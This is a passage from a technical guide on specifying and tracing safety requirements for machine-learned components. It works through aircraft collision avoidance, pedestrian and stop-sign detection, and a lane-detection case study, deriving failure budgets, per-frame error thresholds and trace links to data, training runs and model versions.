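| Altitude of each aircraft: 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Relative altitude: −10,000 to 10,000 feet | Only the difference matters |
| Any latitude and longitude | Omitted | Location does not affect vertical advice |
| Vertical rate: −5,000 to 5,000 feet per minute | Same range | The network needs it directly |
| Horizontal airspeed: 0 to 600 knots | Omitted | Belongs to the horizontal network |
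| Satellite positioning by GPS | GPS inaccuracy: none | Sensor property, assumed negligible |
| No entry | Pilot reaction time: 0 seconds | Found through the diagram of an encounter |

The limit on relative altitude follows from other entries. The network covers a period of up to 60 seconds ahead. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, they close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time, so a larger gap poses no immediate threat.

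An earlier ODD for the same kind of system, from the MLEAP research consortium, listed six ranges. The DLR version for the horizontal network has 16 entries, one of which limits encounters to aeroplanes. Under the shorter list, the training data could have included helicopter flights.

In the DLR tables, Werner and colleagues leave the distribution of every varying condition blank until someone has collected the data. Without these distributions, nobody can calculate how often the network will fail in service. The format also can't express a range that depends on another condition, such as different speed limits under different flight rules.

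### When nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

PYCASX is an easy case because its conditions are mostly numbers and the original table gives the right answer for any input. There is no such table for a camera system that must find pedestrians. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* uses "pedestrian" as its example of a hard-to-specify concept. Anyone defining the word would have to decide whether it covers a child in a pram, someone pushing a bicycle, a person lying in the road and a reflection in a shop window, and could never list every such case.

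People who label training images decide, one at a time, cases that the written requirements don't settle, so the labelled examples carry part of the specification. This part is unreliable because people label inconsistently. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average.

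Labelling can also change how good a model appears to be. Hawkins and colleagues describe a study in which three retinal specialists labelled medical images. When the specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote, the same model's measured errors fell by 30%.

Labelling rules must be requirements with their own IDs. Suppose a detector must place every pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position. Someone has to define that position, since an outstretched arm can reach more than 50 centimetres from the middle of the body. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that labellers mark the part of the person closest to the road. If half the labellers mark the middle of the body instead, the detector can fail the test without making a dangerous mistake, or pass while wrongly placing an arm outside the car's path.

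The practitioners whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed found this part of the breakdown especially hard. They could often work out roughly how accurate the perception system had to be, but not how precise the labels had to be to achieve that. Labellers were confused about which lane a car occupies while it is changing lanes. One participant said that clients sometimes set clear accuracy requirements that their data made impossible to meet.

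One response is to specify only what people can state with confidence. Shahbeigi and Hawkins review a 2019 proposal by Salay and Czarnecki for such partial specifications, which developers can use at several stages of development. For example, a program can check every output against the rule that no pedestrian is four metres tall, even though that rule doesn't define a pedestrian. Developers can also describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe figure, which captures how bodies look and move better than a list of pixels does. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* proposes a benchmark of concepts connected with "pedestrian", which developers can compare with the data set. If the benchmark includes wheelchair users and the data set doesn't, the team knows to collect images of them.

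Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification workable, but note that it is hard to decide how much is enough. They expect monitoring during use to cover some of what the specification leaves out.

Another response is to measure what people can see. Engineers often require a model to withstand "small" changes to an image without defining small. *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) takes the limit from studies of human perception. For example, if volunteers recognise road signs reliably until fog removes 60% of the contrast (an invented figure), the component must cope with all fog up to that level. The paper demonstrates the approach on an object detector. The later *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses the same principle for reliability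 requirements on machine vision.

Basing requirements on human performance gives engineers a defensible range of conditions that stakeholders can understand. It doesn't establish how many errors are acceptable within that range. It also requires nothing of the component in conditions where people fail. Low sun blinds drivers as well as cameras, but someone crossing the road at sunset still expects the car to stop. Requirements based on human performance work best as a minimum, with further ones added from the hazard analysis.

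### Performance and robustness requirements under AMLAS

Under AMLAS, engineers turn the component's safety requirements into at least two kinds of model requirement. Performance requirements set a measurable standard, such as placing a feature within 5 pixels of its true position. Robustness requirements specify the variations under which the model must still meet that standard, such as changes in lighting or in a person's pose. Experts then check by review or simulation that a model meeting both would make the system behave as intended.

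Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply this to the stop-sign detector from the ISO/PAS 8800 example. Their wording of SR2, the requirement on false signs, has only one reading: the chance of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame. From the three component requirements they derive two for the model:

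- MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score, between 0 and 1, combines missed signs, false detections and how closely the model's box around a sign overlaps the labelled box.
- MLR2 requires the same score across six features, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels.

MLR1 is easy to test but hard to connect to safety. Hawkins and colleagues had themselves warned in 2021 against relying on a single or generic measure. The overlap score is a particular problem because SR3 requires the detector to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

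Suppose a sign 60 metres away is 20 pixels wide in the image, and the car calculates distance from that width. A predicted box that is one pixel too narrow overlaps the correct box by 95%, which is excellent by the usual standards, but the car would place the sign about 63 metres away, an error of more than three metres. Paterson and colleagues recognise that the overlap threshold needs justification, and propose showing that a box which fails the threshold also fails SR3. The team needs to show instead that every box which fails SR3 also fails the threshold, because otherwise a model can satisfy MLR1 while violating SR3.

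MLR2 can also be read in two ways. It could require varying one feature at a time, which means testing 21 levels, or testing every combination of levels, which means 1,728 cases. A detector might work in heavy rain and on a half-hidden sign but fail when the two occur together, so the requirement has to state which reading applies.

In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins found little work on systematically deriving safety requirements for ML components or linking them to the system's requirements. Robustness has no agreed formal definition. Metrics such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that the model finds, do not translate directly into safety, because a detector with 99% recall could still miss mainly the people directly in front of the car. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also conclude that AMLAS sets out what developers should demonstrate but gives few detailed techniques for doing it.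 Burton, Hodge and colleagues, who worked through a lane-detection case, likewise count specifying traceable requirements among the most significant challenges.

### Using failures to revise the requirements

However carefully a team works, it won't foresee every condition that matters. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL, which deliberately looks for failures and uses them to revise the requirements as well as the model. It starts from a standard formula in requirements engineering:

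D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions about the world (D) hold and the system behaves as specified (S), the requirement (R) is met. A failure under realistic conditions means that at least one of the three needs to change.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that brakes when an image-recognition model detects a pedestrian. A search program generated scenarios that varied the pedestrian's size and clothing, the direction of crossing and the weather, and favoured those in which the car broke a requirement. The team discarded failures outside the intended conditions, such as extreme fog, and grouped the rest by cause. One group consisted of children, who appeared too small in the image for the model to be confident about them. Children are plainly within the operating domain, so the team tried changes at four levels:

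| Level | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but braking at short distance was still late |
| Data | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenarios that had failed, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in moderate fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Data | Brief retraining on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
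| System | Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Child collisions fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, response time and confidence, with graded braking | Clearer guarantees |

The larger detector shows why a better benchmark score is not enough. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute its late braking to slower processing, but it was only 1.6 milliseconds slower. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about two centimetres in that time, so something else was probably involved.

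The other results are also preliminary. The extra training data came from the same simulator as the tests, so the improvement may not carry over to real streets, and the original fog experiment had only five runs per type of pedestrian. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of REAL from that of ordinary repairs such as retraining. The framework contributes a record that connects each failure to the requirement it broke and to the change that followed.

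Changing the requirements is the riskiest of these repairs because a team can remove any failure from the test results by declaring its conditions out of scope. If the team excluded moderate fog after the fog failures, the results would improve, but pedestrians would be no safer unless something also stopped the car from driving itself in fog. Such a change should therefore go back to the owner of the original expectation and through the same approval process as any other baseline change.

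### What a requirement record contains

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (2023) discusses expressing requirements for ML components through plain language, user stories, diagrams, formal notation and the data itself, and proposes a table. A table suits tracing because an empty field is easy to see. The record below is for PYCASX's vertical network. Its conditions come from the DLR work, but the IDs, threshold and other entries are invented. The record assumes a design without the Safety Net, so the network has to meet the requirement alone.

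| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | MR-14 |
| Parent | SYS-9: The system shall not advise a manoeuvre towards the intruder |
| Statement | The network shall not advise a climb where the reference table advises a descent, or the reverse, more often than the threshold allows |
| Rationale | Reversed advice can cause a collision. Simulations at this error rate still met the 99.9% target in SE-2 |
| Conditions | Both aircraft are aeroplanes; relative altitude up to 10,000 feet; vertical rates up to 5,000 feet per minute in either direction; 0 to 60 seconds until the aircraft are too close; pilot reacts immediately |
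| Metric | Reversed advisories as a share of all encounters |
| Threshold | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Verification method | Test on encounters kept out of training and sampled at the frequencies expected in service |
| Owner | Lead engineer for advisory selection |

The rationale deserves the most attention, because a parent ID shows only that somebody connected two requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend adding a satisfaction argument, a written explanation of why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. In MR-14 the simulations provide that explanation, and an assessor can ask to see them.

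The conditions also make the unrealistic assumption that pilots react instantly, which Werner and colleagues adopt from earlier research. If a pilot takes five seconds to respond while both aircraft approach each other at the maximum vertical rate, the vertical gap between them shrinks by about 830 feet, which is more than the entire 500-foot margin in SE-2.

### Common faults

Most faults in these records are visible before anyone trains a model:

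- The team presents a benchmark score as a safety requirement. If nobody can name the harm that becomes more likely when mean average precision falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the figure is a quality target and needs a different parent or none.
- An expectation has no child. Sometimes the team gave the job to a pilot or another component and forgot to record it, in which case the link should lead there. Otherwise, nobody is doing the job.
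- A derived requirement never reaches the safety analysts. The zero reaction time in MR-14 came from the component's ODD and not from a pilot, so the analysts may know nothing about it. They need to add a realistic delay to their simulations and check SE-2 again.
- The threshold is finer than the labels can support. If qualified labellers disagree about 5% of the images, a test against those labels can't reliably distinguish a model that is 99% accurate from one that is 98% accurate.
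- The statement gives a rate without saying what it is a rate of. One missed pedestrian in a thousand could refer to frames, people or journeys. A car that films 30 frames a second can miss a pedestrian in several frames and still brake in time, but missing the person altogether could be fatal.

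## Deriving numerical thresholds for a model: a lane-detection example

A threshold's rationale has to connect it to a safety target, but few published examples show the whole calculation. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt this calculation for a neural network that finds lane markings. They start with a limit on how often a car may leave its lane and end with four numbers that a developer can test. Their short paper leaves the full derivations to follow-up work, which may close some of the gaps described below.

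The network is part of an automated lane-centring function, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The network locates the lane markings in images from a camera. A lane tracker combines these locations over time to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers accordingly. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. Overtaking is out of scope.

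### From the car to the lane detector

The top requirement, S-SR001, is that the car stays inside a safe drivable area under all conditions in the ODD, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of non-stop driving. Two requirements on the perception system follow from it:

- P-SR001: the error in the car's estimated sideways position shall not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
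- P-SR002: extrapolation shall not last more than 0.94 seconds. The tracker extrapolates when it sees no markings and extends the lines from earlier frames.

A later requirement expresses the 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, which implies that the camera takes 100 frames per second. The 143 frames in P-SR001 therefore last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres. When the car is centred, it has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres leaves 0.29 metres to spare. Shahbeigi and colleagues attribute the 0.66 metres to a calculation of the safe drivable area, but they don't show that calculation or the one behind the 143 frames.

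Limiting the number of consecutive errors makes sense because a car can't drift far in a hundredth of a second. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car followed another vehicle that it sometimes failed to detect. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar limit for a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

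### Dividing the failure budget

The 10⁻⁸ in S-SR001 is a budget for the whole system, and each part gets a share. Shahbeigi and colleagues took their data for this step from Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, who analysed a year of test drives in California. Companies testing there must report each disengagement, when the driver or the system ends automated driving. Of 2,629 disengagements, 1,229 came from perception, including 157 from lane detection. The case study doesn't show how it used these counts, but simple proportions reproduce its figures:

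10⁻⁸ × 1,229 / 2,629 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for perception

10⁻⁸ × 157 / 2,629 = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for lane detection

This method gives the largest allowance to whatever fails most often today. That is practical, since a budget that no supplier can meet is useless, but the data are a poor match for the case study. Richter and colleagues assume that disengagements track failures, and their hourly rates imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, which suggests city streets rather than highways. Object detection accounted for 708 of the disengagements, but lane centring doesn't use it. Part of the budget is therefore reserved for a component the system doesn't have, which makes the limit on lane detection stricter than necessary.

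The target is ambitious. Lane detection in the California cars caused a disengagement about once every 2,100 hours, roughly 800,000 times as often as the case study allows.

Engineers can instead divide the budget according to what each error would lead to. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, divide it among hazards and break the risk from each hazard into three factors:

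P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error sequence, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

Only the middle factor depends much on the perception component, so its limit can be higher in situations that are rare or where an error is unlikely to cause a failure. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors in highway driving can become vehicle failures. If that held for lane centring, the perception component could make about five times as many severe errors as it could if every one caused a failure, and still meet the same vehicle-level target. The estimate assumes that misses don't depend on speed, which the paper acknowledges may not be entirely true.

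### Writing an error rate into a requirement

Engineers often write requirements from a template to avoid leaving out an essential part. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a popular set of such templates. Shahbeigi and colleagues use it to require that their detector pass the lane positions it finds to the tracker whenever markings are visible. This requirement is clear, but it doesn't specify how accurate the positions must be or how often they may be wrong.

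They build their own syntax on FRET, a NASA tool that accepts requirements in restricted English. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes how the tool explains each requirement's exact meaning in words and diagrams, translates it into temporal logic (a formal language for statements about time) and lets users simulate the result. The original version could express 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing, but no probabilities.

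The new syntax adds fields for these. The right-hand column below uses figures from the case study where available, but the confidence level is invented.

| Element | What it specifies | Lane-detector example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Highway in sunshine |
| Condition | What must be true for it to apply | Markings are visible |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Sideways error of a detected marking |
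| Relation and acceptance criteria | The acceptance threshold | No more than 0.66 metres |
| Input number | The frames over which to judge it | Not exceeded for more than 143 frames in a row |
| Probability of failure | How often the component may violate it | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Confidence | How sure the team must be | 95% |

The case study leaves the confidence element for later work. It describes confidence both as the share of time for which a condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement. These differ, so a team using the syntax needs to choose one.

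In December 2025, two months after the case study's conference, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added a probability field to FRET in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, raising the number of combinations to 560. The example in the table could now be written in FRET's language as "Whenever markings_visible the lane_detector shall with probability > 0.9999999994 within 143 ticks satisfy lateral_error <= 0.66." A tick here is one frame, so the error must return to 0.66 metres or less within 143 frames of any moment when markings are visible. FRET still has no field for confidence.

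Mavridou and colleagues placed the probability after "shall" because its position changes the meaning. Suppose snow partly covers the markings on one drive in a thousand, and the requirement is "With probability 0.99, if snow partly covers the markings, the detector shall find them". A detector that fails every time snow partly covers the markings would pass, because the other 999 drives meet the requirement automatically. With the probability after "shall", the detector has to find the markings 99% of the time when snow partly covers them.

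### Four requirements on the component and four on the model

Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish the component's requirements (MLC-SR) from the model's (ML-SR), as AMLAS does. The component has four:

- MLC-SR001 applies the 0.66-metre tolerance to the markings on the left and right of the lane.
- MLC-SR002 concerns false markings. It uses a length of 30 centimetres to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint.
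- MLC-SR003 concerns missed markings.
- MLC-SR004 limits runs of frames without any detection to fewer than 94.

They then translate these into quantities that a developer can calculate from a labelled test set:

- ML-SR001: accuracy, the share of frames that the model classifies correctly, shall be at least 0.889.
- ML-SR002: recall, the share of real markings that the model finds, shall be greater than 0.910.
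- ML-SR003: precision, here the share of reported markings that are real, shall be greater than 0.995.
- ML-SR004: the mean squared error in the position of correctly detected markings shall be less than 0.66 metres.

Their traceability table links each requirement to its parent and gives each link a J-number, which refers to a paragraph in the paper that justifies it. All of the component requirements trace up to S-SR001 through P-SR001 and P-SR002. In short form, the rest of the table is:

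| Component requirement | Justification for this requirement | Model requirements below it | Justification for those links |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLC-SR001 (position) | J1 | ML-SR001 | J1 |
| | | ML-SR002, ML-SR003 | J6 |
| | | ML-SR004 | J7 |
| MLC-SR002 (false markings) | J3 | ML-SR002, ML-SR003 | J5 |
| MLC-SR003 (missed markings) | J4 | ML-SR002, ML-SR003 | J5 |
| MLC-SR004 (runs without detection) | J2 | ML-SR002, ML-SR003 | J6 |
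| | | ML-SR004 | J7 |

Like the rationale field in MR-14, the J-numbers make it possible to check each link.

### Carrying the thresholds across weather and road types

The four model requirements apply to only one set of conditions, which Shahbeigi and colleagues call POD0. A partial operational domain, or POD, is a subset of the ODD that differs from every other POD in at least one attribute. If POD0 is a highway in sunshine, POD1 might be the same highway in rain. Engineers add PODs one at a time, attach a set of model requirements to each, and merge them until together they cover every condition that affects the model. Road surface quality belongs in a POD because it affects how visible the markings are. Air temperature may not belong in one, but engineers still record that they left it out so that a reviewer can compare the merged PODs with the full ODD.

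The number of PODs grows quickly as factors are combined. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which a car's camera can degrade, such as a scratched lens, a loose mounting or low light, and sorts them into five types. Combining the factors within each type and removing impossible combinations leaves 12 to 108 situations per type and 252 in all. Each situation becomes a POD in which a requirement must hold, such as finding pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. These situations don't include a scratched lens in low light, because the two factors belong to different types. Combining all five types would produce more than 80 million situations, and the paper leaves how to pick out the most critical ones to future work.

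The failure budget also has to cover all of the PODs together. Salay and colleagues weight the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs. Suppose it rains during 10% of driving and the lane detector fails at a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour in sunshine. It can then fail at up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in rain:

0.9 × 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Engineers can't copy the accuracy threshold from POD0 to the other PODs, even if every POD gets the same failure rate. Salay and colleagues use a separate formula for each condition to connect errors in single frames with dangerous runs of errors. In their example of a car misjudging the position of oncoming traffic, they treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but not errors caused by a reflective car body, because the same reflection affects every frame. At the same average accuracy, the reflective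 car is therefore much more likely than rain to cause a long run of errors.

### How the assumption about runs sets the threshold

Shahbeigi and colleagues need such a formula too, and they use two different ones.

For MLC-SR004, they conclude that the detector can report nothing in at most 79.8% of frames. This includes frames where there is no marking to find, because the tracker has to extrapolate in those as well. They don't print the formula, but the figure follows from treating the frames as independent. If each frame has probability p of containing no detection, then 94 in a row have probability p⁹⁴, and

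p⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.798

The same assumption applied to the 143 frames of MLC-SR001 would allow the model to be wrong in 86% of frames, which nobody would accept in a lane detector. The allowed error rate is this high because 143 independent errors in a row are extremely unlikely even when most frames are wrong.

For MLC-SR001, the case study therefore assumes that errors tend to persist. It models this with a factor of 1.05, by which the probability of failure grows from frame to frame, and concludes that the model can be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames. The following formula reproduces that result:

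p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives p = 0.027

Changing the growth factor changes the threshold drastically:

| Assumption about 143 consecutive frames | Highest permitted error rate per frame | Lowest permitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Probability grows by 2% per frame | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame (case study) | 0.027 | 0.973 |
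| Probability grows by 10% per frame | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Shahbeigi and colleagues call their model conservative but give no source for the 1.05. The safety target, by contrast, hardly affects the result. The budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ appears to be a rate per hour, but the calculation applies it to a single run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such runs end to end, so this would allow at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, 150 times the limit for the entire system. Correcting this only lowers the permitted error rate from 0.027 to 0.026. Even if the permitted probability of a run were 1, which amounts to no safety target, the formula would give 0.031.

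The formula behaves this way because, from the 76th frame on, it multiplies by "probabilities" greater than 1, reaching about 28 by the last frame. If each factor is capped at 1, the permitted error rate rises to about 0.24, so an accuracy of 0.76 would be enough.

That does not justify relaxing the requirement, because the model also underestimates the chance that an error will repeat at the start of a run. Under the case study's assumptions, an error in one frame raises the chance of an error in the next from 2.7% to only 2.8%. Images taken a hundredth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a marking in one will probably miss it in the next. If the chance of a repeat were a constant 95%, about one error in 1,500 would turn into a run of 143. Staying within 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run would then require new errors to begin in no more than about one frame in a million.

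Engineers can measure persistence instead of assuming it by playing recorded drives through the detector and timing how long its errors last, separately for rain, low sun and worn paint. Testers can later use the same measurements to work out how much evidence a set of clustered frames provides. Engineers also need them to set the MLC-SR004 limit, since a stretch of road with no paint also lasts for many frames. With the 5% growth formula, that limit would fall from 79.8% of frames to about 8%.

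Measurements of this kind do not cover systematic failures. Shahbeigi and colleagues want developers to eliminate these failures and require the team to repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure in validation.

### Reading the justifications

A trace link depends on its written justification, and several justifications in the case study don't support their links. A program that searches for missing links wouldn't find this problem, because every model requirement has a parent and every link has a J-number.

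The table links MLC-SR004 to ML-SR004, probably by mistake. MLC-SR004 covers runs of frames in which the model detects nothing, but ML-SR004 covers position errors in markings the model detects correctly, and a frame with no detection has no position error to measure. The paragraph labelled J7 derives ML-SR004 from MLC-SR001 and doesn't mention MLC-SR004.

ML-SR004 has the wrong unit. Squaring an error in metres gives square metres, so a mean squared error can't be compared with 0.66 metres. If the requirement means 0.66 square metres, a detector that is always wrong by 0.8 metres passes, because its mean squared error is 0.64 square metres, even though it exceeds the tolerance in P-SR001. If the intended limit was a typical error of 0.66 metres, the threshold should be about 0.44 square metres.

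Even with the right unit, an average can't limit how many consecutive frames are wrong. Over 15 seconds of driving, or 1,500 frames, the detector could place both markings two metres too far left for 150 frames in a row and be perfect the rest of the time. Its mean squared error would be 0.4 square metres, which passes, but the car's estimate of its position would have been badly wrong for a second and a half. ML-SR001 to ML-SR003 also use averages. None of the model requirements retains the limits of 94 and 143 consecutive frames, so the trace needs another requirement that sets a maximum run length.

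The recall and precision thresholds are supposed to keep total errors within 2.7% of frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues write that they explored valid combinations of missed, false and absent markings, but they don't list the combinations. A recall of 0.910 would result, for example, if the detector correctly reported a marking in 20.2% of frames and missed one in 2%. But markings are visible most of the time on a well-painted highway. If 1,000 frames all contain a marking, a detector with a recall of 0.910 misses 90 of them, a 9% error rate. The two thresholds together guarantee the 2.7% limit only if markings appear in no more than about 29% of frames.

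The two thresholds also make ML-SR001 redundant. Any model that meets both has an accuracy of at least 0.905, which is above the 0.889 required by ML-SR001.

The figure of 0.889 has the weakest justification. The 2.7% limit requires an accuracy of 0.973, as the case study states, and 0.889 permits four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues say they balanced the calculated figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", and they call 0.889 a practical lower bound. This may be reasonable, since other parts of a car can compensate for a weak detector. But they don't identify the mitigations or explain how much each contributes. For this link, the table refers to a J1 in the section on model requirements, but the only paragraph labelled J1 is in the previous section and explains a different requirement.

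A team that wants to use the lower figure should write each mitigation as a requirement with its own ID. For instance, if a stored map of the road supplies the lane position when the camera fails, one requirement would state how accurate the map must be and how quickly the tracker must switch to it. ML-SR001 would link to that requirement and to the calculation that turns 0.973 into 0.889. If the carmaker later drops the map to save money, engineers can follow the link back to the accuracy threshold, which they will have to raise or justify in another way.

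## Linking requirements to data, training runs and model versions

A model requirement such as ML-SR001 sits in the middle of a trace. The links above it lead to the safety target that justifies its threshold. Engineers have to decide where the links below it should end, because they can't end in code as they would in a conventional project. Engineers also have to record enough about the data and training to show which model produced each test result.

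### Three places to end a trace

Borg, Englund and Durán discussed this problem in a short paper for Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues' *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), a workshop collection. Their example is a car that must stop for crossing pedestrians and relies on a neural network to detect them. They named three possible end points for a trace from this requirement: a "safety cage" around the network, an interpretable model of the network, and the examples used to train and test the network. They left comparing these options to future research.

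A safety cage, or monitor, is ordinary code that checks the network's inputs and outputs and overrides the network when a check fails. In PYCASX, such code could project both flight paths forward and block any advice that would bring the aircraft closer together. The trace for SYS-9 could then end in a few lines of code that a reviewer can read. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a reusable safety argument for this design, with separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour.

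A monitor can only enforce rules that somebody can write down. It can reject a detection of a pedestrian four metres tall, but it would have to detect pedestrians itself to catch one the network has missed. The system also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor rejects an output. This is easier to provide when the system advises a pilot, who can manage without advice for a moment, than when it drives a car on a motorway, which can't simply ignore its camera.

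Tracing a requirement into an interpretable model would come closest to tracing it into code. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes NASA research on this. Researchers look for a pattern of neuron activity that corresponds to a concept in a requirement, such as "runway ahead". They substitute the pattern for the concept in the requirement, then use verification tools to check that the network gives the required output whenever the pattern occurs. The weakness is that the pattern may not fully match the concept. If it doesn't occur for runways in fog, for example, the proof doesn't cover them.

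Training and test examples are the easiest end points for trace links today, because engineers can tag each image with the conditions it shows. But training images show only what engineers gave the network, and it may have learned something else from them. The bear detector could have learned to look for snow even if every training picture had a correct trace link. Test images partly address this problem because they show how the network behaves.

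A team can trace requirements to more than one end point. It can give a monitor its own requirements and trace them to code in the usual way, while tracing the network's requirements to data and test results, as in EASA's guidance. Neuron patterns can serve as extra evidence where researchers have found convincing ones.

### What takes the place of code

Aravantinos and Diehl worked out the data-based approach in more detail in 2018. For each item that a conventional project delivers, they looked for one that plays the same role in developing a neural network:

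| Conventional project | Neural network |
|---|---|
| System requirements and high-level software requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Handwritten code for the network's structure, plus the weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data, with some failures expected |
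| Low-level tests | None |
| Executable code | The same |

In the second row, the data, the architecture and the learning configuration play the same role for a training program as low-level requirements do for a programmer. The configuration covers every other influence on training, such as the loss function (a measure of how wrong each answer is), the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions. Together, the three should uniquely determine the trained network.

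A link between data and a requirement can be too general to be useful. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in urban traffic, every urban image in the data set traces to it, so the link doesn't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the domain into parts such as roundabouts and one-way streets. Each image traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. A part is too coarse if it has too many images and too fine if it has too few, though each project has to set its own limits. These parts serve much the same purpose as slices of the ODD, so a team can use one list for both its data and its test results.

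Aravantinos and Diehl also propose tracing engineers' decisions by linking each version of a network to its score on an agreed metric and to the version before it. Engineers usually arrive at a network by trying a design, measuring it and changing it, and the final design rarely shows why they chose it. With these links, a reviewer could check whether every change improved the score. If the team changed the metric halfway through, it would have to recheck the whole chain.

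A developer could defeat this by delivering the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl considered making every developer start from an approved simple network and add one layer at a time, but some designs show no benefit until they have several more layers. Suppliers might also object, because the history could reveal trade secrets. The SAFECOMP safety conference rejected the paper in 2019. One reviewer found the proposals too sketchy, and another objected that links to training data give no confidence that the network will meet its requirements.

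Later guidance includes much of the data-based approach. EASA, for example, has objectives on data sources and version control. Agogino and colleagues recommend linking the characteristics of the data to the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD). They consider this straightforward for measurable inputs such as airspeed and altitude, but a known gap for high-dimensional inputs such as images. The history of training attempts is also worth keeping, if only because it shows how often the team used the same validation data to choose between models.

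### A link model for one requirement

The example below follows one requirement on the stop-sign detector down to its test results. All IDs and figures are invented.

| Item | Identifier | Content | Trace links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model requirement | MR-27 | Miss no more than 2% of stop signs in rain | derives from SYS-20 |
| Data requirement | DR-8 | At least 20,000 training images of stop signs in rain, by day and by night | derives from MR-27 |
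| Training data set | TRD-14, hash 9c41… | 600,000 labelled images, including 24,000 of stop signs in rain | satisfies DR-8 |
| Labelling rules | LAB-3, version 2 | Draw the box around the visible part of the sign | governs TRD-14 and TSD-6 |
| Training run | RUN-212 | Training code, network architecture, settings, random seeds, software and hardware versions | trained on TRD-14 |
| Trained model | hash 5be0… | Weights at the end of the run | produced by RUN-212 |
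| Deployed model | hash e27a… | Smaller version for the car's computer | converted from 5be0… |
| Test set | TSD-6, hash 71d8… | 5,000 stop signs in rain, filmed on other drives | samples the conditions in MR-27 |
| Evidence record, trained model | ER-339 | 60 signs missed (1.2%); verdict: pass | verifies MR-27; tested 5be0…; used TSD-6 |
| Evidence record, deployed model | ER-340 | 65 signs missed (1.3%); verdict: pass | verifies MR-27; tested e27a…; used TSD-6 |

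A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel or weight changes the hash, whereas the contents of a file called `signs_final` can change without anyone noticing. For a data set, the team can hash every image and its label, list the hashes in a file, and hash that file too. Hashing the images separately from their labels also reveals any images that appear in both the training and test sets. Hashes don't reveal incorrect labels or near-duplicates, such as two successive frames from the same drive.

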